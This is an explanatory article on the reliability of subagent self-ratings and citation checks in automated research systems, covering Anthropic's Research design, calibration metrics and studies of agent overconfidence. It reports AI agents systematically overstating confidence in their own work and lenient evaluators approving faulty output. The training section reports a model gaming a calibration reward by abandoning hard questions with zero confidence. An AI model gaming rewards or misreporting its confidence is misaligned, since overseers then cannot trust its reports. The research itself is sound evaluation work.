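# Self-rating by subagents and citation checking in automated research: how reliable they are and how they fail

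## What are self-ratings and citation checks in an automated research pipeline?

An automated research system takes a question, searches for relevant material and writes an answer with sources. It runs on AI agents, which are language models that call tools, such as a search engine or a page reader, in a loop until the task is done. A deep research system is one that searches the web over many steps and returns a long report with citations. In multi-agent designs, an agent called the orchestrator divides the question among several subagents, which each work on their part and report back.

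The orchestrator cannot reread everything its subagents read, and the person who receives the report is not going to, so both need a quicker way to tell good findings from bad ones. They can use two signals, self-ratings and citations. A self-rating is a score that a model gives its own output, such as a probability of being right or a grade for quality. A citation links a claim to a source, and a citation check tests whether the source exists and supports the claim. Language models usually produce both the ratings and the citations, so both can be wrong in the same ways as the text they accompany.

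### From a question to a cited report

Research, a feature of Anthropic's AI assistant Claude, is a convenient example because the company has described it in some detail. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the design, and the company released example prompts with it. The blogger ArthurChiao (2025), in *[译] Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的(2025)*, a Chinese translation of the post, reproduced the English prompts for the system's three kinds of agent. Suppose a user asks about the state of the semiconductor shortage, a subject Anthropic uses in its examples.

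The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, first classifies the question as one that needs several views of a single issue, one that splits into independent parts, or one that needs only a single lookup. Based on this, it uses one subagent for a simple fact, three to five for a question with several sides, and normally no more than twenty for a very broad question. It then saves its plan to an external memory, because the system cuts off the model's context, the text it can take into account at once, beyond 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

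The next step is delegation, which early versions did badly. When subagents were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one explored the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The published prompt therefore requires each subagent's instructions to include an objective, an output format, suggested sources and clear boundaries. Its sample instruction for the chip question is a paragraph long. The subagent should start with the quarterly reports of TSMC, Samsung and Intel, prefer original sources to news aggregators, look into government responses, and return a dense report with dates and figures.

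Each subagent sets itself a budget of tool calls, from under five for an easy task to fifteen for a hard one, and the system terminates it if it makes more than twenty. It searches, reads the promising pages in full, reasons about the results and chooses the next query. The subagents work in parallel and cannot coordinate with one another. Each then condenses its findings into a short report, which the lead agent works from. Information can be lost in this handover, a risk Anthropic compares to a game of telephone. It suggests that subagents save some outputs to files and pass the lead agent only references to them.

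The lead agent combines the reports and decides whether it needs more research. If so, it creates new subagents or changes its strategy. Otherwise, it writes the final report without citations, because under its prompt a separate CitationAgent adds those. That agent receives the report and the source documents, and adds citations wherever a document directly supports the text. It may not change the text itself, and according to its prompt, the system will compare the result with the original and reject it if the two differ.

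When the CitationAgent finds no support for a sentence, it cannot correct or delete the sentence and can only leave it without a citation. Its prompt also discourages citations for common knowledge and allows that not every statement needs one. Readers therefore cannot tell whether an uncited sentence was too obvious to need a source or the agent found none. Anthropic describes this step as ensuring that all claims have proper attribution, but the prompt's rules do not guarantee that.

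Dividing the work among subagents lets a system search more broadly. In Anthropic's internal evaluation, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. The design did especially well on questions that split into separate parts, such as naming the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500. Much of the gain probably comes from reading more. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Reading more also produces more intermediate findings that some agent has to accept or reject.

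The models in this account are now old. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) show that Opus 4 was removed from Claude's model selector in January 2026, but they list no change to the design of Research between August 2025 and mid-November 2026. Anthropic's undated help page *Use research on Claude* lists the feature as available on paid plans and presents its "easy-to-check citations" as a reason to trust the findings.

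Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, gained dynamic workflows in late May 2026. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) explains that in these workflows Claude writes its own arrangement of agents for the task. One built-in workflow, /deep-research, adds a checking stage that the 2025 description of Research lacks. According to Anthropic's documentation, verifier agents cross-check the claims, and the workflow drops those that fail before the user sees the report. If the verifiers cannot check a claim, for instance because of an API error, the workflow keeps it in the report and lists it as unverified.

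### Where a model judges its own work

In almost every part of this pipeline, a model judges its own work or another model's. The subagent starts by judging its sources. Its prompt lists warning signs, including unnamed sources, marketing language and cherry-picked data, and instructs it to flag doubtful results for the lead agent. Human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms, pages built to rank well in search engines, over academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic then added guidance on source quality to the prompts. The published subagent prompt also forbids using a tool named evaluate_source_quality, which it describes as broken.

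An agent also rates its own work implicitly when it decides whether to stop. A subagent should stop when further searches bring nothing new, and the lead agent should stop when it can give "a good enough answer". In the prompt's example, a request for the five fastest-growing startups, the lead agent should stop and submit as soon as it has identified the most likely five "with high confidence". In effect, the agent compares its confidence with a threshold. But the prompts don't require it to state either number, so nobody can check later how often "high confidence" turned out to be right.

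The CitationAgent makes the final judgment, which is whether a document supports a sentence. Since it did not write the sentence, this is a self-rating only in a loose sense, and the separation probably helps. In later work on web design and coding, Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own output even when it is plainly mediocre, and that making a separate evaluator sceptical was far easier than making the agent that did the work self-critical. The separate evaluator was still lenient at first. It would find a real fault, decide the fault didn't matter and approve the work, and it needed several rounds of tuning to reach a reasonable standard.

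During development, Anthropic also used an LLM judge, a language model that grades model output. In a single call, the judge gave each report a score from 0.0 to 1.0 and a pass or fail grade, using a rubric that covered factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. Anthropic found this more consistent, and closer to human judgment, than using several separate judges. However, the rubric defines factual accuracy as whether claims match their sources, so a report that repeats a source's error could pass on that criterion.

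Automated pipelines rely this heavily on model judgment because stronger checks are often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks formal proof checkers highest, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, then human judgment, weak signals and model opinion. A claim about the chip shortage, for example, can't be tested by running code. Even in computational research, where outside checks are easier to build, only 38% of the 24 runnable systems in the survey had a reported method for verifying that a result was new, while 83% had released code. The 38% is approximate because the survey's coders agreed less about novelty checks than about code release.

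### The forms a self-rating takes

The most direct way to get a rating is to ask the model for one. The answer is called verbalized confidence, a probability or score that the model states in words or numbers, as when a subagent adds "90% confident" to a finding about Intel's capacity. This takes a few tokens and works with any model. But the number is generated text, and nothing in how it is generated guarantees that it matches how often the model is right.

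A quality grade, such as 8 out of 10 for a finding or 0.8 on a rubric, is different from a stated probability. If a subagent gives each of many findings a 0.8 probability of being right, about four in five should be right, and this can be tested. A grade of 0.8 for completeness or source quality can't be tested this way until someone defines what counts as success. Without that definition, we can still check whether better work gets higher grades, but not whether 0.8 is too high.

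At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Token-probability confidence is a score that combines the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, their product is 0.68. Because the product shrinks as an answer gets longer, many methods use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.88. Both scores measure the likelihood of a particular wording. "In 2027" and "by the end of next year" may express the same finding and split the probability between them. For this reason, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that uncertainty in language should be computed over meanings rather than tokens. The method also requires access to the token probabilities, which a user who sees only the finished text does not have.

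Measuring agreement among repeated attempts requires no such access. The system runs the same task several times and rates each answer by how often it appears. If seven of ten attempts put the end of the shortage in 2027, that answer gets a rating of 0.7. In a research pipeline, each attempt may be a full rollout, which is one complete run by an agent from the question to the final answer, so the method can use a lot of compute. A multi-agent system already uses about fifteen times the tokens of a chat, by Anthropic's count. A wrong answer can also get a high rating if many of the attempts rely on the same mistaken page.

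### Measuring whether ratings are right

Self-ratings can fail on calibration or discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual success. If ratings are well calibrated, work rated 80% turns out right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well ratings rank correct outputs above incorrect ones, regardless of the exact numbers.

Suppose the subagents on the chip question return five findings with ratings of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. A human checker finds them right, wrong, right, wrong and right, respectively. The mean rating is 0.88 and the accuracy is 3 out of 5, or 0.60, so the ratings are on average 28 percentage points too high.

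Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this comparison into a general measure. It sorts outputs into groups with similar ratings, takes the gap between mean rating and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |accuracy of group − mean rating of group|

ECE is 0.28 when all five findings are in one group, but rises to 0.38 when each distinct rating has its own group, because a group of one finding can only have an accuracy of 0 or 1. ECE figures are comparable only if they use similar groupings and enough data.

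AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and rating every correct output above every wrong one gives 1.0. Three correct and two wrong findings make six pairs. The correct finding at 0.95 is rated above both wrong ones, the one at 0.90 ties with one and is rated above the other, and the one at 0.80 is rated below both. That gives 3.5 points out of 6, or 0.58, barely better than chance. With so few findings, breaking the single tie would change the result to 0.50 or 0.67.

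The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, reflects both failures. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where right counts as 1 and wrong as 0. Lower scores are better. For the five findings, the squared differences are 0.0025, 0.81, 0.01, 0.7225 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.317. Almost all of it comes from the two confident mistakes. Rating every finding 0.60, the average success rate, would score 0.24, which is better than the individual ratings scored.

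The table compares these ratings with two alternatives for the same findings, using a single group for ECE.

| Ratings (outcomes: right, wrong, right, wrong, right) | Mean rating | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.317 |
| 0.99, 0.95, 0.98, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.365 |
| 0.60 for every finding | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.240 |

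The ratings in the second row have the worst calibration and the worst Brier score, but their order is perfect. An orchestrator choosing the best three findings by these ratings would pick the right ones. The flat rating of 0.60 has no calibration error but is useless for choosing among findings. Subtracting 0.28 from each of the original ratings corrects their mean to 0.60 but only lowers their Brier score to 0.239, practically the same as the flat rating's, because their order carries so little information.

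All of this applies to single findings, but a rollout has many steps. Suppose a run has ten steps, each rated 0.95 and right 95% of the time. All ten steps succeed in about 60% of runs if the errors are independent, 95% if the errors always fall together in the same runs, and 50% if no run ever contains more than one error. The step ratings are equally well calibrated in all three cases. Lin and colleagues conclude that calibrated steps do not guarantee a calibrated run. They also found that step errors are linked in real agent traces, as expected when each step builds on earlier output. They propose measuring ECE at several checkpoints along a run, since a single score at the end comes too late to change what the agent does.

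### Measuring whether citations hold

A citation can fail more simply than a rating can, by pointing to a document that does not exist. OpenAI's guide *Citation Formatting* tells developers to define what a model may cite and to validate citations before they reach the user. This validation can catch citations to missing documents. Checking whether an existing document supports the claim requires an entailment test, which determines whether a passage, if true, is enough to establish the claim. Suppose a report states that a new chip plant will open in 2027 and cites a press release in which the company says it hopes to open the plant that year. The press release is real and relevant, but the citation fails because the company's hope does not establish that the plant will open then.

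Two measures summarize these tests over a whole report. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Suppose the chip report contains ten claims that need a source. The CitationAgent attaches one citation to each of eight claims and leaves two uncited, and six of the eight citations pass the entailment test. Precision is 6 out of 8, or 0.75, and recall is 6 out of 10, or 0.60.

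As with calibration and discrimination, one measure can be excellent while the other is poor. An agent that cited only the three safest claims, all correctly, would have a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.3. Anthropic instructs the CitationAgent to cite only where a document directly supports the text and to avoid unnecessary citations, which favors precision over recall. Recall also depends on who decides which claims need a source. If the checker counts only sentences that already carry a citation, the two uncited claims are left out and recall rises to 0.75, even though the report hasn't improved.

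Neither measure tests whether a claim is true. Anthropic's early agents tended to choose content farms as sources. If a report had cited these sites for every sentence and repeated them accurately, it would have scored 1.0 on both measures, even if the sites were wrong.

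## How well can agents tell whether their own work is right?

In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that language models could partly predict which questions they would answer correctly. They called the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". But judging whether you know the capital of France is much easier than judging success on a long task with tools, where an agent chooses dozens of actions and any of them can go wrong.

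Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended the idea to such tasks. Their measure, P(IS), short for the probability that "I succeed", is a rater's estimate, based on what it has seen, of the chance that an agent running on a given model will complete a task. In coding, the estimates were far too high and barely separated successes from failures. In later experiments on research questions, the estimates were similarly overconfident, but those made after the agent had finished were much better at ranking successes above failures.

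### Ratings before and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues randomly chose 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across about four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, in runs of up to about 15 minutes. Tests determined whether each patch (the code changes an agent submitted) solved the problem.

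A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read files and search the code's history but not run anything, because that might have revealed the test results. These estimates are self-ratings in a slightly loose sense, because the rater has the same abilities and blind spots as the agent that wrote the patch but no memory of writing it.

Before the work, the rater had only the task and the existing code; afterward, it also had the finished patch. In a variant of the later review, the prompt included an instruction to look for bugs before giving a number.

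| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean prediction before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean prediction after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean prediction after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
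| Brier score after the work | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score after a search for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Predictions made after the work exceeded the actual success rates by 34 to 55 percentage points. Across all models and methods, raters gave 62% of failed attempts a score of 0.7 or more, but gave only 11% of successful attempts a score below 0.3. An orchestrator that relied on these scores would accept many bad results and reject few good ones.

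The AUROC values are close to 0.5, the value expected from random guessing. Overconfidence would matter less if the agents reliably rated their successes above their failures. The AUROC estimates are also imprecise. For ratings made after the work, the 95% interval is 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude, so both include 0.5. Gemini solved only 22 tasks, which leaves few successes to compare with its failures.

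All three models ranked tasks slightly better before doing the work than after, even though they had less information then. None of the differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues call the consistency suggestive, which seems fair, although the three results aren't independent because the models faced the same 100 tasks.

As probability estimates, the agents' ratings were less accurate than using each model's overall success rate for every task. That would have given a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. Every method in the experiment scored worse, including the search for bugs.

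### Doubt during the work

If an agent's confidence fell when a run was going wrong, a system could stop the run early and save the cost of finishing it. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by showing the rater the first 25%, 50% and 75% of each run's steps. Mean confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, 87% to 67% for Gemini and 58% to 17% for Claude. By the 75% point, Claude's mean confidence was below its true success rate of 27%.

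This doubt was almost useless for predicting whether a run would succeed. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, and average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other. For Claude, larger falls were weakly correlated with success, with confidence dropping by 46 points on tasks it solved and 38 on tasks it failed. Stopping the runs with the steepest falls would therefore have tended to stop those more likely to succeed.

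Gemini is a partial exception. Its ratings ranked runs somewhat better as the work went on, with AUROC rising from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the later two. At the last checkpoint, the ratings were still 45 points too high on average.

### What a search for bugs adds

The bug-finding prompt gave the best calibration of the methods tested. It reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of the review from $0.23 to $0.52 per task, because the rater took almost twice as many steps.

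Asking a reviewer to look for bugs helped on a task where the agent had to make a new identifier available in the search results of Open Library, an online book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave it 85%. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, noticed that a later function would drop the new field from the output, and gave the patch 25%. The patch failed.

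But a prompt like this could improve calibration without helping the model find faults. When most attempts fail, any instruction that lowers a model's ratings will bring them closer to the truth. To separate these effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the prompt lowered ratings on successful and failed attempts. If the prompt helps the model find real faults, it should lower ratings more on failed attempts.

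GPT's ratings fell by nearly the same amount on failures and successes (11 points on one group and 12 on the other), so the prompt only shifted everything down. A standard statistical recalibration of the ordinary ratings achieved an ECE of 0.01 without any search for bugs. Gemini's ratings fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. These differences suggest that the prompt helped both models tell failures from successes, and their AUROC rose, but neither difference is statistically significant at this sample size (p = 0.18 for Gemini and p = 0.09 for Claude).

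The experiment also measured agreement among the three models. Before the work, their predictions fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding review, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. Wrong agreements therefore fell from about 76 tasks to 27, while correct ones rose from about 11 to 17. The raters had different information as well as a different prompt, so the prompt may not explain all of the improvement. Still, agreement among models from three different companies can be nearly useless as evidence when all three are too optimistic.

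### From coding to research questions

Research reports usually lack such decisive tests, and there is less evidence on research agents. According to *DualStake* (2026), a study of confidence in deep research systems, the calibration of these systems has received relatively little attention. The closest comparison uses research questions with short, known answers.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. The questions came from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Each agent could search the web and read pages. It attempted every question eight times and rated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step.

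The agents were also overconfident. Halfway through a run, their mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of runs ended in a correct answer. By the end, mean confidence had dropped to 65%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34. The final ratings were still good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Their AUROC averaged 0.85 across models and benchmarks, and the lowest for any combination was 0.74. They ranked answers better than token probabilities did and, except on Humanity's Last Exam, better than agreement among the eight attempts. BrowseConf, a method that restarts a search when final confidence is low, relies on this ranking.

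Ratings made partway through a run were again poor. At the halfway point, no measure had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were still below 0.70. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction during a run. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different combinations of clues, then rose to 85% when it found the page of Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer. The agent's early ratings were of searches it later abandoned, so they had little to do with its final answer.

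Agents changed direction in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 8.5 times per run on average. Before the last change, their confidence had almost no correlation with correctness, but within five steps after it the correlation reached 0.3 to 0.5. The pattern also held among questions of similar difficulty. In coding, where early actions change files and limit what the agent can do next, agents changed direction less often and their mid-run confidence was a better predictor of correctness. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, confidence halfway through a run had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for three of the models.

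On Terminal-Bench, final confidence reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87, so coding as such doesn't explain the weak ranking that Kaddour and colleagues found. A more likely explanation is how easily the rater can see a failure. The agents on Terminal-Bench ran commands and saw the results, and a BrowseComp agent can check whether a candidate fits every clue in the question, but the patch reviewers could only read code. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It left two simulated environments out of its main comparison because failure there was so obvious that simple self-ratings already did about as well as possible.

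Errors in much of a research report are hard to detect. A subagent asked for the causes of a chip shortage has no list of clues to check its answer against, and it can return a coherent account that omits the most important cause. The AUROC of 0.85 is therefore probably optimistic for open-ended research, though reasonable for looking up specific facts.

AUROC can also be high for reasons that don't help an orchestrator. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that a rating given during a run may separate successes from failures because it reflects how easy the task is, how well the attempt is going or how close the run is to ending. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model in three simulated environments, step position and output length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, while the untrained model's stated confidence achieved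 only 0.46 to 0.58. Lin and colleagues tested four models in runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

After training on the outcomes of its own runs, Hathidara's agent could recognize from the first step which tasks it would probably fail. It remained much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An orchestrator can use predictions of failure to decide which questions need more work, but choosing among several subagents' answers to one question depends on the weaker skill.

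### Why search raises confidence

Research agents spend most of their time searching, which may inflate their confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence tools from verification tools. Evidence tools, such as web search, return material that may be irrelevant or wrong, while verification tools, such as a code interpreter, carry out an instruction and return a definite result, which can include an error message.

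The researchers tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on factual questions and mathematics problems. The tools were a search tool over a Wikipedia archive for the factual questions and a code interpreter for the mathematics. The model worked without tools, with tools it was only prompted to use, and with tools after reinforcement learning (RL), which taught it to use them by rewarding correct final answers. The table gives the model's mean confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three settings, so better accuracy cannot explain a rise in confidence.

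| Questions | No tool | Tool, prompting only | Tool, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Using search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while using code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often crashes, but a search engine nearly always returns something, and the results contain no sign that the agent's answer is wrong. The agent may then become more confident just because it searched, or mistake a passage that shares words with the question for support.

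In one example, a model was asked when Bombay became Mumbai. The reference answer is 1995. Without tools, the model answered 1 May 1996 with 80% confidence. A search then returned one passage dating the official change to November 1995 and another dating it to 6 March 1996. The model chose the March date and raised its confidence to 95%, and the version trained to search gave the same date with 100% confidence. The conflict between the sources should have lowered the confidence of both.

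The table doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because both changed together. The model had no search tool for the mathematics problems, and its confidence in wrong mathematics answers started at 0.97, leaving little room for an increase. It could still be overconfident when using code. In one case its program failed with a syntax error, and it answered 0 with 85% confidence when the correct answer was 16. With Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, confidence moved in the same directions, but search raised it by only 0.6 and 1.7 points. The effect could be small in today's largest models.

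### How far training helped

Xuan and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with a different reward. An obvious design gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared gap between confidence and outcome, as in the Brier score. Under that rule, an answer given with zero confidence earns 0 whether it is right or wrong, so a model can avoid losses by giving up on hard questions and reporting zero confidence. With this reward, the 3B model's accuracy on Natural Questions dropped to 22%, compared with 43% under ordinary training.

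Their alternative keeps every correct answer above every wrong one. With stated confidence q between 0 and 1, the rewards are:

Correct answer: 1 + ½ × (1 − (1 − q)²)

Wrong answer: −½ × q²

A correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so the model always earns more by being right. The reward also favors honesty, because if an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals p.

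The new reward left accuracy about the same and substantially improved calibration. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions outside the training data, ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for the 3B model and from 0.44 to 0.15 for a 7B model, and AUROC rose for both. On the two training datasets, however, ECE for these models remained between 0.24 and 0.33, so they were still clearly overconfident.

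With live web search instead of the Wikipedia archive, ECE fell for all three models in the main experiment, most of all for Qwen3-4B, from 0.14 to 0.03. But AUROC also fell for two of the three, from 0.83 to 0.79 and from 0.83 to 0.77. Those two models' confidence ratings matched their accuracy more closely on average, but were slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A 14B model improved on both measures.

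Some of the large improvements in calibration come from little more than the model stating lower confidence. On WebWalkerQA, a test of finding information across linked web pages, the trained 3B model got only 3.0% of questions right and had an ECE of 0.033, down from 0.868. A model that stated zero confidence every time would have had an ECE of 0.030. The trained model's AUROC was 0.498, which is chance. The Mumbai question shows the same limitation. After training, the model still gave the wrong March date, but with 0% confidence. This helps an orchestrator, which would discard the answer, but the model had not learned to resolve the conflict between its sources.

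### Proposed causes of overconfidence

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch anchors the reviewer, whose estimate rises because the patch looks plausible. On one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the rater gave a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on an exact internal name that it could not look up. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer gave 82%, but the patch failed. Two other results fit this explanation. Ranking ability was slightly lower after the work, and Claude's average estimate rose from 17% late in the run to 61% for the finished patch, which no longer showed the agent's difficulties. An orchestrator that reads only a subagent's polished summary doesn't see such difficulties either.

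Anchoring may make the ratings less informative, but it cannot be the main reason they are so high, because the raters were just as overconfident before they saw a patch. Seeing one changed GPT's average by about three points, lowered Claude's slightly and lowered Gemini's by 22.

Another proposed cause of overconfidence is commitment to past actions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) found overconfidence in all five models tested, including GPT-5.1. Matsnev suggests that an agent asked to rate an action it has just chosen justifies the action rather than criticizing it, but did not test this explanation separately. Zhang and colleagues cite consistent evidence from studies of models' internal workings, in which stated confidence tracked how committed a model was to its answer more closely than whether the answer was correct.

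Commitment may add to overconfidence, but separating the rater from the work does not eliminate it. In the coding experiment, raters were overconfident about patches they had not written. This included patches from another company's model, so a preference for their own work does not fully explain the overconfidence either. When Li and colleagues asked for confidence in a separate call after each step, the ratings were still uninformative until near the end.

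Training may be a more general cause of overconfidence. When a reward counts only correct answers, a wrong guess scores no worse than admitting ignorance, and stated confidence has no effect on the reward. The search results above fit this account, since training for accuracy raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers by another five to six points. The success of the modified reward also supports it. But the same kind of training lowered confidence in wrong answers when the model used code, so its effect seems to depend on whether the model also encounters visible failures. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an earlier stage that trains a model on people's preferences between answers, may also contribute. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, cite evidence that calibration worsens after this stage.

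Prasad and Nguyen tested how models' confidence changes during an argument. They had ten models from early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, debate policy questions in pairs. In each of three rounds, both sides privately estimated their chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%, regardless of the topic or the debaters' skill. A total above 100% therefore shows overconfidence, without anyone having to decide who was right.

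Models' average confidence that they would win a debate rose from 73% to 83% after they read their opponents' objections. In 62% of the debates, both sides finished with a confidence of at least 75%. Differences in ability cannot explain this, because confidence also rose, from 64% to 75%, when models debated identical copies of themselves. Models told that their chance of winning was exactly 50% began at 50% confidence and still rose to 57%.

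Part of this rise may come from the role, since debaters have to defend one side. A subagent with no position to defend might behave differently. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to treat growing confidence as a sign that a finding has survived criticism when agents argue over it, because both sides can become more confident from the same exchange, even though at least one of them must be wrong to do so.

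### Newer models

Models improved considerably during 2026. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), a September audit, gives some idea of how their ratings compare. It tested one leading model from each of six companies on 41 invented finance and insurance questions, with three attempts at each. The agents had to find the answers in a folder that held either only the relevant documents or those documents mixed with many irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 83% to 89% with only the relevant documents and 68% to 81% with the irrelevant ones added.

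On the document questions, the average confidence rating from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was about 98 out of 100, while about 82% of its answers were right. This 16-point gap is less than half of GPT-5.2-Codex's 38-point gap on coding tasks, but the document questions were much easier, so the smaller gap is not evidence that calibration improved. Sánchez also reports that the models' ratings were the same whether their answers were right or wrong, which would make the ratings useless for choosing among answers.

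The models differed in calibration on an easier test, reading values from charts. GPT-5.6-sol was almost perfectly calibrated, with a mean confidence of 98 and 97% accuracy. Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident, with the same accuracy but a mean confidence of 89. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident, with a mean confidence of 98 but only 84% accuracy. GPT-5.6-sol's mean confidence was about the same on this test as on the harder one, so its confidence seems to depend little on difficulty.

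Each agent had a limited search budget and had to answer when it ran out. Whether an agent answered before then was sometimes more informative than what it stated. With the full folder, GPT-5.6-sol was right 88% of the time when it chose to answer, but only 44% of the time when the budget forced it to. For Fable 5, the figures were 87% and 72%. Gemini 3.1 Pro always answered before its budget ran out, and a third of its answers were wrong. Questions that exhaust a budget are probably harder. An audit of the automatic grader also found that several of the study's conclusions depended on how the grader marked answers. Still, an orchestrator can record whether a subagent stopped by choice, without asking it for a rating.

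## Can a model grade the quality of its own findings and ideas?

Sánchez could mark the agents' answers right or wrong because every question had a known answer. An orchestrator also needs to know things about a finding that have no known answer, such as how important, new or complete it is. Automated systems often use grades to settle these questions. In *EvoSci* (2026), a multi-agent system for scientific discovery, a reviewer agent scores each of the system's research ideas for novelty, feasibility, expected effectiveness and scientific excitement, and gives an overall score and a confidence level for its review.

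We can test a model's quality grades even though, unlike probabilities, they don't predict a particular event. We can check whether the model gives the same score when it grades the same work again, whether experts give similar scores, and whether work with higher scores later turns out better. The first check is the easiest but the least informative, because a model that gives everything 8 out of 10 is perfectly consistent.

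Some models give most things nearly the same grade, which barely helps an orchestrator choose between them. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models grade creative choices on a seven-point scale, and Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. In *Play Favorites* (2025), the average scores that models gave one another mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0.

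Agents are also poor at predicting whether their conclusions would hold if the analysis were repeated. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent reviewed finished data analyses and estimated how many of 100 reruns, each with slightly different but reasonable decisions, would reach a more positive conclusion. The rank correlation between its estimates and the actual reruns was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when they contained none, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

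### Agreement with experts

Experts disagree about research ideas, which limits how well any grader can agree with them. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals from nine systems, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The scores of the three best LLM judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59, and the paper concludes that these judges are a reasonable proxy for expert assessment.

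That comparison makes the judges look slightly better than they are, because averaging two experts' scores removes some of the noise. If a third expert agreed with each of the two as closely as they agreed with each other, the third expert's scores would have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average. The best judges' correlations were slightly lower, though 50 proposals are too few to be sure of the difference.

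Agreement was even lower on finished reports. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had five people compare each of ten pairs of reports written by automated research systems. Two people who saw the same pair chose the same report 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A model that matched experts on 58% of such pairs would do as well as another expert, but its choices would be weak evidence of which report was better.

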